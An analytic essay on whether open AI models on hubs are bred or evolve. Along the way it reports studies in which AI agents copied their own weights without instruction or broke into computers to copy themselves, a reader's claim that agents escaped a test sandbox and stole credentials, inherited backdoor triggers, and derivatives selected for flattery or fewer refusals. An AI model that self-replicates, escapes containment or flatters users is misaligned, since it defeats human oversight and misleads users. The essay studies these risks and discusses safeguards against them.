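Boudry's longer essay was the basis for a July commentary in PNAS, and a version of it appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Boudry accepts that many people influence which open models succeed but denies that this makes selection blind. Thousands of farmers and dog owners created medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without a central programme, often without thinking of their choices as breeding. They wanted different things and so produced different breeds. Having many people choose among AI systems could likewise make it less likely that all the systems become selfish in the same way.

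Some of those selectors have bad intentions, and Boudry does not deny the harm. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the damage followed from their pursuit of profit. In the same way, if someone breeds a model for abuse, the harm comes from human intentions. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed an AI for killing. On this view, reducing the harm means changing what breeders want or are allowed to do.

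Boudry concedes more than he seems to intend by making the comparison with medieval farmers. In the usual account of cereal domestication, wild wheat scattered its ripe seed, so early farmers who cut whole stalks gathered more seed from plants that kept theirs. They sowed what they had gathered, and the trait spread without anyone aiming for it. Darwin called this kind of process unconscious selection. Spengler, Tang and Dal Corso (2025) describe how domestication research has shifted from explanations based on rapid, deliberate breeding to ones based on slow, unconscious processes in many lineages at once.

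Human control may not define domestication. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships with people, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic species that have gone wild, notes that when people propagate a species, they affect it unintentionally as well as through deliberate selection.

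Traits that nobody chose can therefore arise even when there are many breeders. Such traits need not be dangerous. Wheat, for example, became more useful when it held on to its seed. An observer can't conclude that people chose a trait just because people did all the copying.

Boudry and Friederich also expect selection to be weaker when traits pass between unrelated lineages, and they think open-source AI may be especially prone to such transfers. Weights seldom mix this way on Hugging Face, where only about 3% of the links that Horwitz and colleagues mapped lead to a second or later parent. But data, code and distilled answers cross between families too, and hub tags record little of this. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares such borrowing to the way bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from other species.

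### A safety-removed model that people ask for

The largest publisher of compressed models with their safeguards removed works roughly like this. A maker removes the refusals from a popular model, says so in the model's name and uploads it. Someone without enough memory to run it asks the publisher for a smaller version. The publisher's software quantizes the model and uploads the result, which a few hundred people download. The copy inherits the lack of refusals, and it exists because that particular model was in demand.

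All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, but the model does nothing to get itself copied. Boudry can call this breeding because people wanted a model without refusals and got one, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry can call it ecology because no one, including the developer, controls the overall outcome. The maker may have wanted a model for fiction, the person who asked for the copy may test security systems, and one of the downloaders may be a criminal.

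The loss of refusals in derivatives can't settle the dispute, because people openly chose to remove them. Boudry's account explains this trait better, because it predicts which models will spread based on what users say they want. The ecological account better explains why deleting copies rarely works, since no one person modifying the models can eliminate them all.

Automation may blur the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution. AI agents set up by people now create some of the repositories on Hugging Face. If an agent also decides which model to modify and which result to keep, the person who set it up may control reproduction only by leaving the program running, and would then be a breeder only in a weak sense.

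### What would show selection for traits nobody chose

Neither side has published detailed predictions about hubs, but their arguments imply some.

| Situation | If hubs are collections of breeders | If hubs are ecosystems |
|---|---|---|
| Different groups of users | Their models become more different from one another | Their models come to share traits that help any model spread |
| A trait that users would reject if they knew of it | It becomes rarer once they find out | It can keep spreading if it gets models copied |
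| A hub starts deleting some models | People disguise them on purpose | The models that are hardest to find also survive and multiply |
| People lose interest | Copying stops | Copying continues if the models can arrange it themselves |

Today's derivatives would clearly stop multiplying if people stopped making an effort, which favours Boudry. The second row is much less settled. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a chatbot's apparent deception differs from deception in nature because the chatbot's spread doesn't depend on fooling anyone. That is probably right for a copy on a company's server. But people copy open models that impress them, so a derivative that flatters its users, or sounds surer than it should, could have more descendants.

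To test this, researchers could measure flattery in many models and their parents to see whether derivatives inherit it. They could then check whether the more flattering models have more derivatives than others of the same size, age and ability. An experiment would give stronger evidence if researchers uploaded pairs of models that differ only in flattery, under neutral names, and counted the copies of each. If people copied the flattering version more often but said they would prefer an honest one, selection would be favouring a trait they had not chosen. The same result in several unrelated model families would make it unlikely that one popular parent had spread the trait by luck.

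The shift towards permissive licences on Hugging Face could be one that nobody chose, but it can also arise because many uploaders make the same change. To show selection, researchers would have to find both a consistent direction of change and evidence that permissive licences cause models to have more derivatives.

Breeders can also get something unwanted by measuring the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, supply the kind of formal model that Marginal Revolution had asked for. In their model, each individual takes one of two actions, choosing the first with probability f. In each generation only one action succeeds, and it is the first with probability p. A lineage that always takes the same action eventually dies out, and the best strategy is to set f equal to p. Any other choice reduces the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation by

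p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the first action succeeds 80% of the time, but a faulty test rewards individuals that choose it 60% of the time. The loss at 60% is 0.092, so typical growth is about 9% below the best possible in every generation. Lo and Zhao show that trying more variants makes the population reach the wrong target sooner. Natural selection on actual results can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

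Something similar can happen when a person tries many ways of merging two models and keeps the merged model with the highest test score. If refusing some requests lowers the score, then the more merges the person tries, the more likely it is that the chosen model refuses less. The correction Lo and Zhao describe would be weaker here, because the people who choose a derivative may never suffer from what it does to others.

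### Hidden failures and the case for precaution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong. As models become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, just as a breeder judges an animal without reading its genes. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding the problem. Over 100 million requests, the model would give about 100 such answers.

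Boudry responds that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. That is a fair reply to the claim that opacity alone makes selection blind, but it is not very reassuring about safety. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. A farmer can warn the neighbours and stop planting a bad potato, but thousands of people may have downloaded a flawed model before anyone notices the flaw, and some will have built derivatives on it.

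Hidden triggers are another example. The April paper says that they persist through ordinary safety training, but Boudry objects that the paper gives no reference for this. The experiments on inherited backdoors support at least part of the claim, since they show that derivatives can inherit a hidden trait. But researchers had planted those triggers, so the results don't show that selection produced the trait.

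The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty shouldn't delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further and say that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, but allows a narrower principle against catastrophes.

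The harm a precaution would do depends on what it forbids. Central control over every copy of every model would end open releases, along with the research and private use that depend on them. A rule against releasing agents that copy themselves would do far less harm, and both sides support such a rule.

### Models that copy themselves

A model running as an agent can copy itself if it has access to its weights file and to another computer. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems did this without explicit instruction and another in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. They say evolution did not produce these abilities, but such copying would allow a move from a breeder setting to an ecosystem.

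A reader who commented on Boudry's second essay thinks the move beyond human control has begun, because AI agents using OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to the comment, the agents stole credentials and set up many short-lived workspaces. That is a serious failure of control, but it would count as reproduction only if the agents also copied the model they run on, which the comment doesn't establish.

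Even a model that copies its own weights does not necessarily evolve. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that exact copies do not vary, so selection has nothing to act on. Hintze therefore built tiny language models that reproduce by writing a program instead. A sandbox runs the program to train a new model, which can then write the program itself. Mistakes in the written program act as mutations.

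The first of these programs was 1,791 characters long and trained a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring programs from each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, and every error broke the code. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, one error in a comment survived, and all 20 children of that model inherited it.

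Five of nine leading models wrote a working self-replicating program of this kind, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that Hintze ran locally did. The programs produce only tiny models, so a large model that writes such a program isn't reproducing its own abilities. Hintze also had a real model with 600 million weights teach a child model. After days of computing, the child had learned the program almost perfectly but only part of the parent's knowledge.

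Selection may also reduce the variation it acts on. Most mutations are harmful, so lineages that copy more accurately tend to do better, and a language model can lower its copying error rate to zero. Some of Hintze's populations did this and stopped evolving. But a model does not need to evolve to cause trouble, just as a computer virus can spread widely without changing.

Derivatives on hubs vary a great deal, but they depend on people to copy them. Models that can copy their own files don't need people, but their copies are identical. An agent that copied its weights, fine-tuned the copy and passed on both would reproduce with variation and without human help. Hintze discusses this but did not test it, and calls it Lamarckian because the copies would inherit what their parents had learned. Even an agent that only compressed itself to fit on a smaller computer would introduce some variation.

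Boudry thinks self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, with other AI systems helping to find escaped systems. Large models would also be hard to hide, since they need expensive hardware that somebody pays for. Both points are reasonable for current models, but smaller models are becoming more capable, and the history of computer viruses is a limited guide to programs that can plan.

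### Measurable thresholds

Regulators need more than the terms "breeder" and "ecosystem" to decide when to intervene. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing five properties of an AI system: whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes persist in later versions, whether it has ways of producing variation, what selection pressures act on it, and what it can access, such as web browsers or rented computers.

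When an ordinary safety-removed model is on a hub, its changes persist, the people who modify it supply variation, and users exert strong selection. It can't start its own copies, and it can reach other computers only if someone connects it to them. The same weights could therefore pass the assessment as a file on a laptop and fail it as part of an agent with a cloud account, so regulators would have to assess the whole system.

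Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent covering adapters, merges, instructions and stored memories. Hugging Face's parent tags are a voluntary version of this for models, but most uploaders leave them blank. Before release, Rana and Singh would require that agents be unable to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, that developers be able to revoke each variant, and that agents pass shutdown tests set in advance.

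Rana and Singh propose rules but don't say how much variation or selection is too much, or how many of the five properties a system may have. Revoking a variant works only while it has to check with a server, and anyone who holds the weights can remove that check. The ban on obtaining computing power without supervision looks easier to enforce, because cloud companies can ask who is renting their machines.
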